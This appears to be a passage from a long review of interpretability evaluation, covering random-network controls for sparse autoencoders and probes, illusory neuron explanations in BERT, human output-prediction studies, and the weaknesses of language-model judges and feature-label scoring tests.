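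Trained models did have more abstract features. In their later layers, but not in those of the random networks, a typical feature responded to a wider range of words. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs have found something real in a trained model, not that SAEs find nothing real there.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model unchanged and randomized parts of the SAE. Each SAE feature has a direction, the pattern it adds to the activations when active. In one version, the directions had to stay close to their random starting points throughout training. On a labeling test where guessing scores 0.50, these features scored 0.88 and those of a normal SAE scored 0.90.

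"Close" is used loosely here, because the limit allowed each direction to turn by about 37 degrees. That leaves a lot of room to learn in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Stricter versions did worse. With the directions completely fixed, a score for making targeted edits to the model's factual answers fell from about 0.73 to about 0.60. When Korznikov and colleagues instead fixed at random which inputs each feature responded to, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7 on the labeling test. Readable labels are weak evidence that an SAE is well trained, but they do depend somewhat on training.

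### A neuron with three meanings

An explanation can also mislead when the network is fully trained. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) listed the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, an older language model from Google.

Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most to those that began with a date and described historical events. Among sentences from novels, it responded most to those describing someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each collection on its own suggested a clear meaning for the neuron and gave no sign of the other two.

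To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had pairs of annotators look for a pattern in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some contained the top sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of all 768 neurons in the layer), and some contained sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from but not whether they were top sentences or random ones.

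| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

How strongly a pattern supports an explanation depends on the alternative it is compared with. A pattern is nearly six times as likely to appear among a neuron's top sentences as among randomly drawn ones, which is good evidence that BERT's activations group similar sentences together. But it is about as likely to appear among the top sentences for a random direction, so it is no evidence that this neuron has a special role. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the fact that BERT places similar sentences near each other, which makes the extremes of almost any direction look coherent. Each collection of sentences also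 covers its own narrow range.

The patterns also depended partly on the annotator, since one found 23 patterns in 40 sets and another found 40 in 25 sets. The annotators had no output to explain, so people can evidently see spurious meaning in a model without knowing its output. The experiments on heat maps, SAEs and BERT show that plausibility is weak evidence. They can't show how much of that plausibility comes from hindsight, because none of them varied what the judges knew about the model's output.

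### Several explanations that all fit

Neuron 221 is an example of a general problem statisticians call non-identifiability, where the available evidence cannot single out one answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

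Many different parts of this network could compute XOR perfectly on their own, and each part had several consistent accounts of which logical step each neuron performed. The researchers also started with two different algorithms for XOR and searched for each inside the network. They found perfect matches for both in several places. These matches held up under intervention, meaning that changing a step in the algorithm had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons in the network.

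Larger models often have several routes to the same output, each sufficient by itself. Sandoval's repair of a model's error in comparing 9.8 and 9.11 worked with any eight of sixteen attention heads. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight from sixteen, so a researcher who tested only one set could have presented it as the circuit.

Competing explanations matter most when they lead to different predictions about inputs that nobody has tried. For example, Lee and colleagues' neuron can be read as representing "doctor" or "male", and these readings lead to different predictions for a female doctor.

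Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can also fit activations well while missing most of the features that produced them. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent.

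Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. One option is to require only that it predict the model's behavior or help people control it. That seems reasonable, as long as someone tests the rival explanations on inputs where they disagree.

### A statistical test against random networks

The dead-salmon paper proposes turning the random-network control into a standard hypothesis test. Its main example is a probe, a simple classifier that learns to read a property from a model's activations. Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT with random weights, and a probe distinguished positive sentences from negative ones better than chance. This is probably because even a random network represents each word consistently, so the probe can learn which representations go with praise.

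The test has four steps:

1. Choose a score for the explanation, such as the probe's accuracy on sentences it was not trained on.
2. Compute the score for the trained network.
3. Give several copies of the network new random weights and repeat the whole procedure on each, including training a new probe.
4. Count how many random networks score at least as well as the trained one.

The count gives a p-value, an estimate of how often a network that had learned nothing would do this well:

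p = (1 + random networks scoring at least as well) ÷ (1 + all random networks tested)

Méloux and colleagues ran the test with 20 random networks and 1,000 review sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, which researchers would normally report as a finding. But none of the layers was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. On a second task, identifying parts of speech, the middle layers were distinguishable.

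With only twenty random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so if even one of them matches the trained network, the result misses the usual threshold of 0.05. This may partly explain the sentiment result, especially since the trained network's advantage over the random ones grew in the later layers. Applying a Bonferroni correction for testing twelve layers would require at least 239 random networks to reach significance.

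The lesson about baselines applies to other controls. Abdelhalim and colleagues trained a regression on BERT's word vectors to predict properties people associate with everyday things. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.25 with the real properties, 0.10 with shuffled ones and 0.01 with random numbers. They describe the shuffled score as nearly as good as the real one, which is an exaggeration. But a researcher who compared 0.25 only with 0.01 would overestimate how much the vectors encode.

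Méloux and colleagues themselves call beating a random network "a very low bar". At least one of the two readings of Lee and colleagues' neuron is wrong, yet both would probably pass this test, because a random network is unlikely to contain a neuron that reliably drives the choice of "el".

### How often researchers judged explanations by example

For years, many papers didn't attempt any such test. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that looked reasonable and that the researchers may have picked for that reason. About 58 percent measured the quality of their explanations in some way, and 22 percent tested them on people.

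By the end of that period, the share of papers relying on examples alone was falling and the share with measurements was rising slightly, but the share with user studies stayed at around 20 percent. Few papers randomized a model's weights to see whether the explanation changed. Adebayo and colleagues had introduced this check only in 2018, and the review lists five papers that used it in a wider set of 361.

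Evidence for the years since 2020 is patchy. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that only 0.7 percent of papers on explainable AI over the previous decade tested their explanations on people. Nauta and colleagues looked at new methods at leading conferences, while the later review covered the literature much more broadly, so the difference between their figures does not show that practice got much worse after 2020.

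The controls have spread from heat maps to SAEs and probes, and some researchers now run them on their own methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which introduces an image classifier with built-in heat maps, randomizes the model's layers and finds that the maps change considerably. The paper goes too far in taking this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". Nauta and colleagues point out that changing with the model's weights is necessary for an explanation to be correct, but not sufficient. The result rules out a map that ignores the weights, but a wrong map could still pass the same check.

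## Experiments in which people predict a model's output

An explanation can pass every control on random networks and still not help people predict what the model will do. The direct way to test whether it helps is to hide the model's output and ask people to predict it. Most of the experiments described here tested image classifiers and small text models that are now old, so their results on particular explanation methods are mainly of historical interest. The design problems found in these experiments apply just as much to studies of newer models.

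### One study from start to finish

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had them learn to predict how an image classifier would label photographs of huskies and wolves. Because its training photographs were biased, the classifier had learned to use the background, such as snow or grass, rather than the animal.

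Each participant completed three rounds. In each round, they first saw five training photographs with the model's answers and, for most participants, heat maps of the pixels that influenced those answers. They then predicted how the model would classify seven new photographs, shown without answers or heat maps. Participants could look back at the training photographs, so the test did not depend on memory. The model was wrong about half of the photographs, so someone who simply recognized the animals would do no better than chance.

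Eight groups of about 30 people took part. Six groups each trained with heat maps from a different attribution method, and one trained with none. The eighth saw maps that were unrelated to the model and marked only the parts of a photograph that tend to catch the eye. If those maps had also raised accuracy, it would probably have been because any heat map makes people pay closer attention.

Colin and colleagues repeated the experiment on two more tasks. One was to tell two plant families apart by their leaves, and the other was to tell kit foxes from red foxes, which the model often confused. The table gives average scores over the three tests for three of the six methods. SmoothGrad averages plain-gradient maps over many noisy copies of the image.

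| Task | No explanation | Maps unrelated to the model | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | GradCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 58.6% | 65.6% | 74.0% | 82.5% |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 84.8% | 85.0% | 82.6% |
| Foxes | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 55.6% | 53.7% |

GradCAM gave an uplift of 21 percentage points on the huskies and wolves. Two other methods were also reliably better than giving no explanation on that task, as were three methods on the leaves and none on the foxes.

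The likely reason is that a heat map shows which part of an image mattered but not what about it mattered. People can easily guess the classifier's rule when the map highlights snow, but when it highlights a fox's ear, the model could be responding to the ear's shape, size or color. Colin and colleagues found that the maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, although with only three tasks there could be another cause. Standard faithfulness scores did not predict which methods would help, and if anything, methods with higher scores helped slightly less.

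### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

Colin and colleagues took the heat maps away during the tests to prevent leakage, since a map could secretly encode the model's answer.

Some explanations openly reveal the answer. LIME, a popular method, approximates the model near one input with a weighted sum, and its printout includes the sum's answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that three earlier studies nevertheless asked people to predict the same outputs that the explanations explained.

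They kept the two apart in their own experiments, with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two small neural networks. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward-simulation test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs on new examples. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs on the same new examples again. The students also took a counterfactual-simulation test, which used edited inputs.

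Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation and found only two clear gains in prediction accuracy. LIME raised accuracy on the income records by 11 percentage points, from about 71 percent. Explanations that compared an input with a similar known case raised accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points, from about 63 percent. Because only a few students tested each method, the other estimates were imprecise. All were compatible with no effect, but most were also compatible with a gain of 10 points or more.

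The two gains are themselves uncertain. Hase and Bansal report 20 comparisons, and at the usual significance threshold about one in 20 will look significant by chance. The explanations also always came second, so practice could account for part of an improvement, as Colin and colleagues observe. But many methods showed no clear gain, which suggests that practice alone did little.

One test item shows how an explanation can fit a known output but fail on the next one. The model had judged the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive. Anchor, a method that looks for a rule sufficient to produce the model's answer, gave the word "bittersweet". The edited sentence replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and had two other changes, and the model judged it negative. Anchor's rule covered only sentences containing "bittersweet", so it didn't apply to the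 edited one. After students had seen an explanation, only 7 of 13 predictions for this item were right, and no method improved on their earlier predictions.

### What people can guess without an explanation

People often predict a model's output better than chance without seeing an explanation. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) studied feature visualizations. These are artificial images that researchers generate to activate one unit of an image classifier as strongly as possible. If such an image reveals what the unit responds to, people who have seen it should be able to predict which changes to a photograph will affect the unit's activation.

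Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square patch covering a different spot, and chose the copy that would activate the unit more. Each of the five conditions had fifty participants from Mechanical Turk. Those given nine feature visualizations for reference were right 68 percent of the time. Comparing this with the 50 percent expected from guessing overstates the benefit of the visualizations, because people with no reference images were right 60 percent of the time. The visualizations improved accuracy by only about 8 points, and simpler references, such as ordinary photographs that activate the unit strongly, achieved most of the same gain, with 66 to 67 percent accuracy.

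Zimmermann and colleagues also tested some rules that don't depend on the unit. Always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object is correct 63 percent of the time, probably because units in an image classifier tend to respond to the objects in photographs.

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020), 796 participants compared explanations of two models that estimate Airbnb prices and chose the model they expected to be more accurate. As a placebo, some participants saw random numbers presented as importance scores. On one version of the data, they still chose correctly 60 percent of the time. They may have done so by picking the model with the smaller error shown on the screen, which was the better model in 6 of the 10 cases. On the same data, participants scored 70 percent with SHAP. With the weights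 of a simple linear model, they scored 47 percent, well below the placebo. Choosing between models is a different task from predicting an output, but comparing SHAP's 70 percent with chance would overstate its benefit in the same way.

### Solving the task instead of predicting the model

People can also predict a model's outputs without understanding the model, by working out the right answers themselves. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, a person who knows the subject will predict about 90 percent of its outputs without reading the explanation. On a yes-or-no test in which the model gets half the items wrong, the same person scores 50 percent. Psychologists call it belief bias when people judge a statement by their prior beliefs rather than by its logical strength. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) applies this concept to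 the problem.

One experiment tested people on versions of BERT that answer a question by selecting words from a passage. One version was usually right. Another was trained to follow a silly rule, which was to take the last word of the question and select its first appearance in the passage. The 123 participants predicted which words a model would select, and saw its real selection after each attempt. To help them predict, some were shown words highlighted using plain gradients or Integrated Gradients.

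| Model | Explanation | Participants gave the model's answer | Participants gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually right | None | 45% | 46% |
| Usually right | Integrated Gradients | 84% | 88% |
| Usually right | Plain gradients | 79% | 81% |
| Silly rule | None | 16% | 48% |
| Silly rule | Integrated Gradients | 58% | 22% |
| Silly rule | Plain gradients | 69% | 6% |

These figures leave out each person's first 15 attempts, which served as training. Even after this training, people who saw no highlighting and faced the rule-following model gave the correct answer three times as often as they gave the model's answer. Of the two methods, Integrated Gradients was better for the usually correct model but weaker when people could not rely on their own knowledge of the answer, so a researcher who tested only the usually correct model would have recommended it.

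Some of the gains may come from leakage. The highlighting stayed on the screen during each prediction and marked the ten words that most affected where the model's selection began and ended, which could include the selection itself. González and colleagues defend keeping it there, arguing that when researchers remove explanations from the test, as Hase and Bansal did, the model becomes so hard to learn that people fall back on their own beliefs. Both concerns are reasonable, and Colin and colleagues partly address them by withholding explanations of the test items but letting people look back at the training examples.

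Whether or not participants see explanations, the test items have to include the model's errors. Hase and Bansal gave correct and incorrect outputs equal weight. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations of a bird classifier, instead records separately whether participants name the right bird and whether they name the bird the model chose. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), language models used in place of human predictors can also bypass explanations.

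### Agreeing with one explanation or choosing among four

Users of an AI system often see its prediction and an explanation together and have to decide whether to believe the prediction. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) compared this situation with a more demanding one in 19 studies with 50 Mechanical Turk workers each.

In the agreement task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. When the explanations were GradCAM maps on bird photographs, people believed 72 percent of the correct predictions and 67 percent of the wrong ones. With the other three explanation methods, they believed between 54 and 63 percent of the wrong ones.

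In the distinction task, people saw explanations for four possible species side by side, without the names, and had to pick the correct one. Guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. People with GradCAM maps succeeded 71 percent of the time when the model had identified the bird correctly, but 26 percent of the time when it was wrong, even though the maps had seemed convincing when shown one at a time.

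Kim and colleagues also asked participants which species the model had chosen. With GradCAM, participants were right 69 percent of the time when the model was correct and 54 percent when it was wrong, so the maps did carry some information about its output. With BagNet, the figures were only 50 and 30 percent. BagNet by design picks the class with the most strongly colored map, so the maps showed its choice, but the four maps looked too similar for people to tell which was most strongly colored.

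Like a typical interpretability paper, the agreement task presents one known output and one explanation. It can't show that explanations cause people to believe wrong predictions, because it had no comparison group without explanations. Kim and colleagues reasoned that with neither names nor explanations, participants would have had nothing to judge. Some of the participants' belief in wrong predictions may come from trust in computers.

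Participants also rated how well they understood the method, on a scale where 3 meant fair and 4 meant good. Their average rating was 3.8 after the task and fell to 3.5 once they learned their scores. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and none said they had done better.

### How correct an explanation has to be

Few of these studies could control how correct their explanations were, because nobody knew the exact reasons for the models' outputs. Baer, Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) by inventing both the data and the model. They preregistered the study and recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree and about a third with a technical background.

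Each trial showed a wandering line, 200 points long, that an AI had supposedly assigned to class A or class B, though there was no real AI. Baer and colleagues had added a peak to each class A line and a valley to each class B line, both 30 points wide. The line's random wandering produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one was hard to pick out by eye. A heat map marked the stretch that decided the class, but participants still had to discover that a peak there meant A and a valley meant B.

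Four groups of about 50 people received maps of different quality. In the most accurate maps, the marked stretch lay exactly over the peak or valley. In the other three groups' maps, it was shifted sideways so that 85, 70 or 55 percent of it overlapped the peak or valley. A 70 percent overlap means a shift of only nine points in a line of 200, and the map looks just as plausible as a correct one. Participants could see the maps throughout as they made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without.

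| Overlap with the true stretch | Accuracy without feedback | Difference from fully correct maps, in points (95% interval) | Named the right rule afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | – | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | −6.6 (−14.8 to +1.7) | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) | 2 of 48 |

Guessing is right 50 percent of the time, so little benefit remained at 70 percent overlap. Baer and colleagues could rule out a further loss of 10 percentage points or more between 70 and 55 percent overlap. It is unclear whether 85 percent overlap is good enough, because the data are consistent with both no loss and a loss of almost 15 points.

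With fully correct maps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 outputs, while many of the others stayed near chance, a split that isn't visible in the averages. At 70 and 55 percent overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Worse maps mainly reduced the number of people who learned to predict the outputs well. Even with a map that was correct by construction, more than half the participants got fewer than 16 right, so faithfulness alone did not make an explanation useful to them.

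Participants' ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to how well they could predict the AI's output. In the groups with 70 and 55 percent overlap, 40 and 37 percent of people agreed that they understood how the AI works, compared with 59 percent in the group with correct maps. In the correct-map group, people who gave higher ratings tended to predict better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43 on the five rating questions. In the other groups, most of the correlations were close to zero. Even with correct maps, the relationship appeared mainly among people who predicted well, although this comparison used subgroups of only 23 and 28 people. A person reading a real explanation doesn't know how correct it is, so they can't tell whether feeling that they understand the AI means they can predict its output.

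Some participants predicted well and still described the wrong rule. Of the 23 high scorers with correct maps, 12 mentioned peaks or valleys, 9 described some other pattern, and 2 reported no pattern. Luck is unlikely to explain their scores, because random guessing would get 16 or more right only about 0.6 percent of the time. Baer and colleagues suggest that the participants who missed the rule may have learned to use the map without forming a correct idea of the rule, or may have been unable to put what they had learned into words. The first possibility matters for interpretability because a researcher could pass a prediction test and then publish a mistaken account of how the model works.

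The experiment had no group without a map, so strictly it measures how much worse people did with incorrect maps than with correct ones, not how much correct maps helped. The near-chance scores could mean that misplaced maps were useless or that they drew attention away from the right place. The imaginary AI was also always right and used one simple rule, which makes it much easier to predict than a language model.

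### Confidence without accuracy

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested the written explanations of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Their 28 volunteers read a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to an edited question, first without GPT-4's explanation and later with it. With the explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, and their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent.

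Hong and Roth's conclusion that the explanations help people anticipate the model is generous, because it rests on a difference of about 15 answers in 700, which could be chance. The explanations seemed to help when they stated a criterion that also applied to the edited question. In other cases, a plausible detail led people to wrong predictions. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this as a sign that the model would call police work dangerous.

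Hase and Bansal's students also rated explanations from 1 to 7 on whether they showed why the system "thought what it did". For the film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in the students' prediction accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. That range is consistent with a modest relationship, but the study found no evidence of one. Explanations that combined several methods received some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve the students' predictions.

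People's confidence can help show which of their answers to trust. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, participants' confidence averaged 2.95 on a four-point scale when their answers were right and 2.32 when they were wrong. But whether an explanation helped is a separate question, and the evidence is fairly consistent that convincing explanations are often not the useful ones. The students gave their ratings while looking at the model's output, a condition that produces hindsight bias in psychology experiments. None of these studies compared them with raters who had not seen the output, so it is unknown how much hindsight bias contributed to the gap between how convincing and how useful the explanations were.

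A chain of thought may be the most convincing kind of explanation, because it reads like a person thinking aloud. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a chain of thought affect later ones. They deleted earlier sentences one at a time and had the model write the later sentence again. In a preregistered test, 80 people then chose, from four earlier sentences, the one whose removal had changed the later sentence. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Even when at least half of them chose the same answer, it was wrong more often than right.

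In one example, the model was working out how far a runner sprints in a week and wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting an earlier sentence that restated that distance made no difference, but deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" made the model write about something else next. The example also shows a weakness in the test, because the model may still have reached its answer in the same way without that sentence, so a person could follow the arithmetic perfectly and get the question wrong.

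### Who took part

Most participants in these experiments were online workers or students, not interpretability researchers. Barez and colleagues recommend testing explanations on held-out inputs against a no-explanation baseline, but warn that expertise can confound the results. An explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may be unclear to an expert in the field where the model is used, and vice versa.

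The little evidence on more expert participants suggests that expertise doesn't help much. In Zimmermann and colleagues' study, the two lead authors took the test themselves and scored 69 percent with feature visualizations and 62 percent with no references, hardly better than the online workers. In Levy and colleagues' chain-of-thought experiment, people with experience of AI did no better than the rest.

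In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was reliable enough to use. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Some versions of the classifier relied on an irrelevant signal planted in the training images. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about signals of this kind and left the other uninformed. None of the three explanation methods helped the uninformed group detect the problem. One method helped the informed group, but only when the signal was easy to see. An explanation may therefore expose a flaw only to people who already know what to look for.

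Interpretability researchers might still do better with their own tools and models, but they have rarely tested this. According to *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), they usually evaluate an explanation by predicting the effects of intervening on a model's internals, and seldom by predicting the model's outputs on inputs nobody has tried.

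## Language models as judges and predictors

Testing explanations on people is slow and expensive, and an SAE can have millions of features, so researchers often use a language model instead, as either a judge or a simulator. A judge reads an explanation and rates how good it is. A simulator uses the explanation to predict something it can't see, such as the target model's output on a new input, and the researchers check the prediction. A judge can rate a useless explanation highly because it sounds convincing, but a simulator scores well only if its predictions are right. That makes simulation the better test, as long as the simulator can't get the answers without the explanation.

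### Judges that rate explanations

Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested judges on explanations of why a fixed set of rules had denied requests, such as applications for public housing. Because the rules were explicit, a program could check whether acting on an explanation might get the request approved. In one case, a family had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, either of which alone bars admission. Google's Gemma-4-12B attributed the denial to the assets. This was true, but if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be denied again because of the home.

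Twenty language models wrote the explanations. Three judges each read 2,800 of them, all for denials with several reasons, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the stated reasons were true, whether changing the facts named would get the request approved, and how good the explanation was overall. The last three columns of the table show how well each rating separated explanations that could lead to approval from those that couldn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

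| Judge | Explanations rated 4 or 5 for correctness | Correctness rating | Outcome rating | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

Many explanations deserved a high correctness rating, since citing one true reason is enough to be correct. But the ratings barely separated explanations that cited a true reason from those that didn't, with a score of only 0.54 to 0.56.

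To answer the question about the outcome, a judge has to predict what the rules would decide if certain facts changed. Two of the three judges did this very well. Asking the question may also have improved their other answers, since GPT-6 Luna's quality rating separated the explanations less well (0.89 instead of 0.94) when it was requested separately. Qwen3.8-27B was much worse at predicting outcomes, and only the exact check revealed this. Researchers who study a neural network have no rulebook to check a judge against, so they can't easily trust its ratings of usefulness without some real predictions to compare them with.

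Judges often see an answer together with its explanation, and the explanation can make a wrong answer seem right. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured this effect in 14 models that can read images. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, then accepted or rejected the answer. The researchers kept the image, question and answer fixed and changed only the explanation. They also tested the judges with no explanation, a comparison that Kim and colleagues' experiments on people lacked.

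| Explanation shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

A plain justification misled the judges about as much as an argument that used persuasion techniques. With a plausible explanation attached, judges accepted more than a third of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one.

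Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, because the judges also rejected fewer correct answers. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate how well a judge distinguishes right answers from wrong ones from how readily it accepts any answer. The explanations made 12 of the 14 judges more willing to accept answers, but did not clearly change their ability to tell right from wrong on average. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected slightly more wrong answers when they saw explanations, though GPT-5.6 Luna showed the effect on a separate set of questions. The effect was largest in open models, so the strongest current judges may be less affected.

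Cai and colleagues also tried shuffled explanations, each taken from a different question on a similar subject. These made all 14 judges more likely to reject answers, and the rejection rate for correct answers rose by about 31 points. So the judges were responding to the content of the explanations, not just to the presence of text. But the difference between real and shuffled explanations doesn't show that the real ones were good, because they also led judges to accept wrong answers. Shuffling is more informative with a simulator, because researchers can check whether the real explanation made the simulator's predictions more accurate.

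### Predicting when a feature is active

Interpretability researchers mostly use simulators to score the labels of SAE features. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. Run the target model on a large body of text and record where the feature is active.
2. Show a language model 40 short passages that activate the feature, with the active tokens (words or parts of words) highlighted, and ask it to write a label.
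3. Give the label and some new passages to a scoring model without revealing where the feature is active.
4. Have the scoring model predict the feature's activity, then compare its predictions with the record.

Three common scores differ in what the scoring model has to predict. In simulation scoring, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, the model estimates how strongly the feature responds to each token. The score is the correlation between these estimates and the real activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. In detection scoring, the model only decides whether a whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it decides whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the feature.

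Suppose the label says that a feature responds to American football positions, especially the tight end. In detection, the right answer is yes for a sentence about the Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski and no for one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In fuzzing, the right answer is yes if the marks are around "tight end" and no if they are around "about" in a sentence on line coaches. Detection and fuzzing take less compute than simulation. Using both can expose a partly wrong label, because a label that names the right words but misses the required context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

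All three scores concern the text that activates a feature, not the feature's effect on what the model writes. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of its input. For such cases they propose intervention scoring. Researchers change the feature while the model is writing, then measure how much more easily a scoring model can guess the label from the resulting text.

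Heap and colleagues' scores for random networks came from a fuzzing test. In such a test, researchers don't give the scoring model the activations, but the way they build the test can still reveal the answers.

### High scores without reading the label

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for simple rules that could pass these tests while ignoring the label and the words of the passage. The main experiment used 1,001 fuzzing runs from Neuronpedia, a public website of feature labels. The runs covered 500 features of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B as the scoring models.

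A run has 20 passages that activate the feature and 5 that don't. In the active passages, the software marks each token whose activation is at least 30 percent of the highest in that passage. It can't do this in the inactive passages, so it marks a fixed number of tokens in each, the average number of active tokens per active passage, rounded up. That average includes active tokens below the 30 percent threshold, which aren't marked in the active passages, so inactive passages have more marks on average, 3.6 compared with 1.9.

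Suppose every active passage activates the feature on two tokens, at strengths of 10 and 2. The cutoff is 3, so only one token gets a mark. Every inactive passage gets two marks. Anyone who noticed this could sort the passages by counting marks, without knowing what the feature responds to. Chen found a real run with this pattern, for feature 24047. All 20 active passages had one mark and all 5 inactive passages had two, so the rule "answer yes unless there are two marks" was right all 25 times.

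Chen measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on active passages and the accuracy on inactive ones. Always answering yes would be correct for 20 of the 25 passages but give a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Over all 1,001 runs, the counting rule reached 0.969, while the language models, which had read the labels, reached 0.838.

This comparison slightly favors the rule, because Chen gave it the number of marks in the inactive passages. In a preregistered test on 500 new features, a version that inferred this number from the marks alone scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On a small set of runs for another model, Gemma 2 2B, it was unclear whether this version beat the language models.

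Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about an explanation only if it meets two conditions:

score with the real explanation > score of the best explanation-free rule

score with a shuffled explanation ≤ score of the best explanation-free rule

In the run for feature 24047, the best rule already gets every item right, so no scoring model can beat it. Even a perfect score from a model that used the label carefully would be no evidence that the label was good.

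The tests for simulation scoring have similar flaws. Most of Neuronpedia's stored passages for GPT-2 are 17 tokens long, with the strongest activation in the middle. Always predicting activity on the ninth token gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activations. For each neuron in GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's files list the five most strongly activating passages first. Predicting activity throughout those five passages and nowhere else gives a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the labels. GPT-4 did not see the order of the passages, so it could not have used this shortcut.

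A scoring model could exploit the clues these rules use, but it may not do so. When Chen gave active and inactive passages the same pattern of marks, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499, which is chance. Llama 3.1 70B's score, 0.861 on the original passages, changed by only 0.001, so the model had apparently not relied on the marks. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have used a different clue, whether the middle token was marked. It accepted active passages 24 percentage points less often when that token had no mark, although those passages may have been harder.

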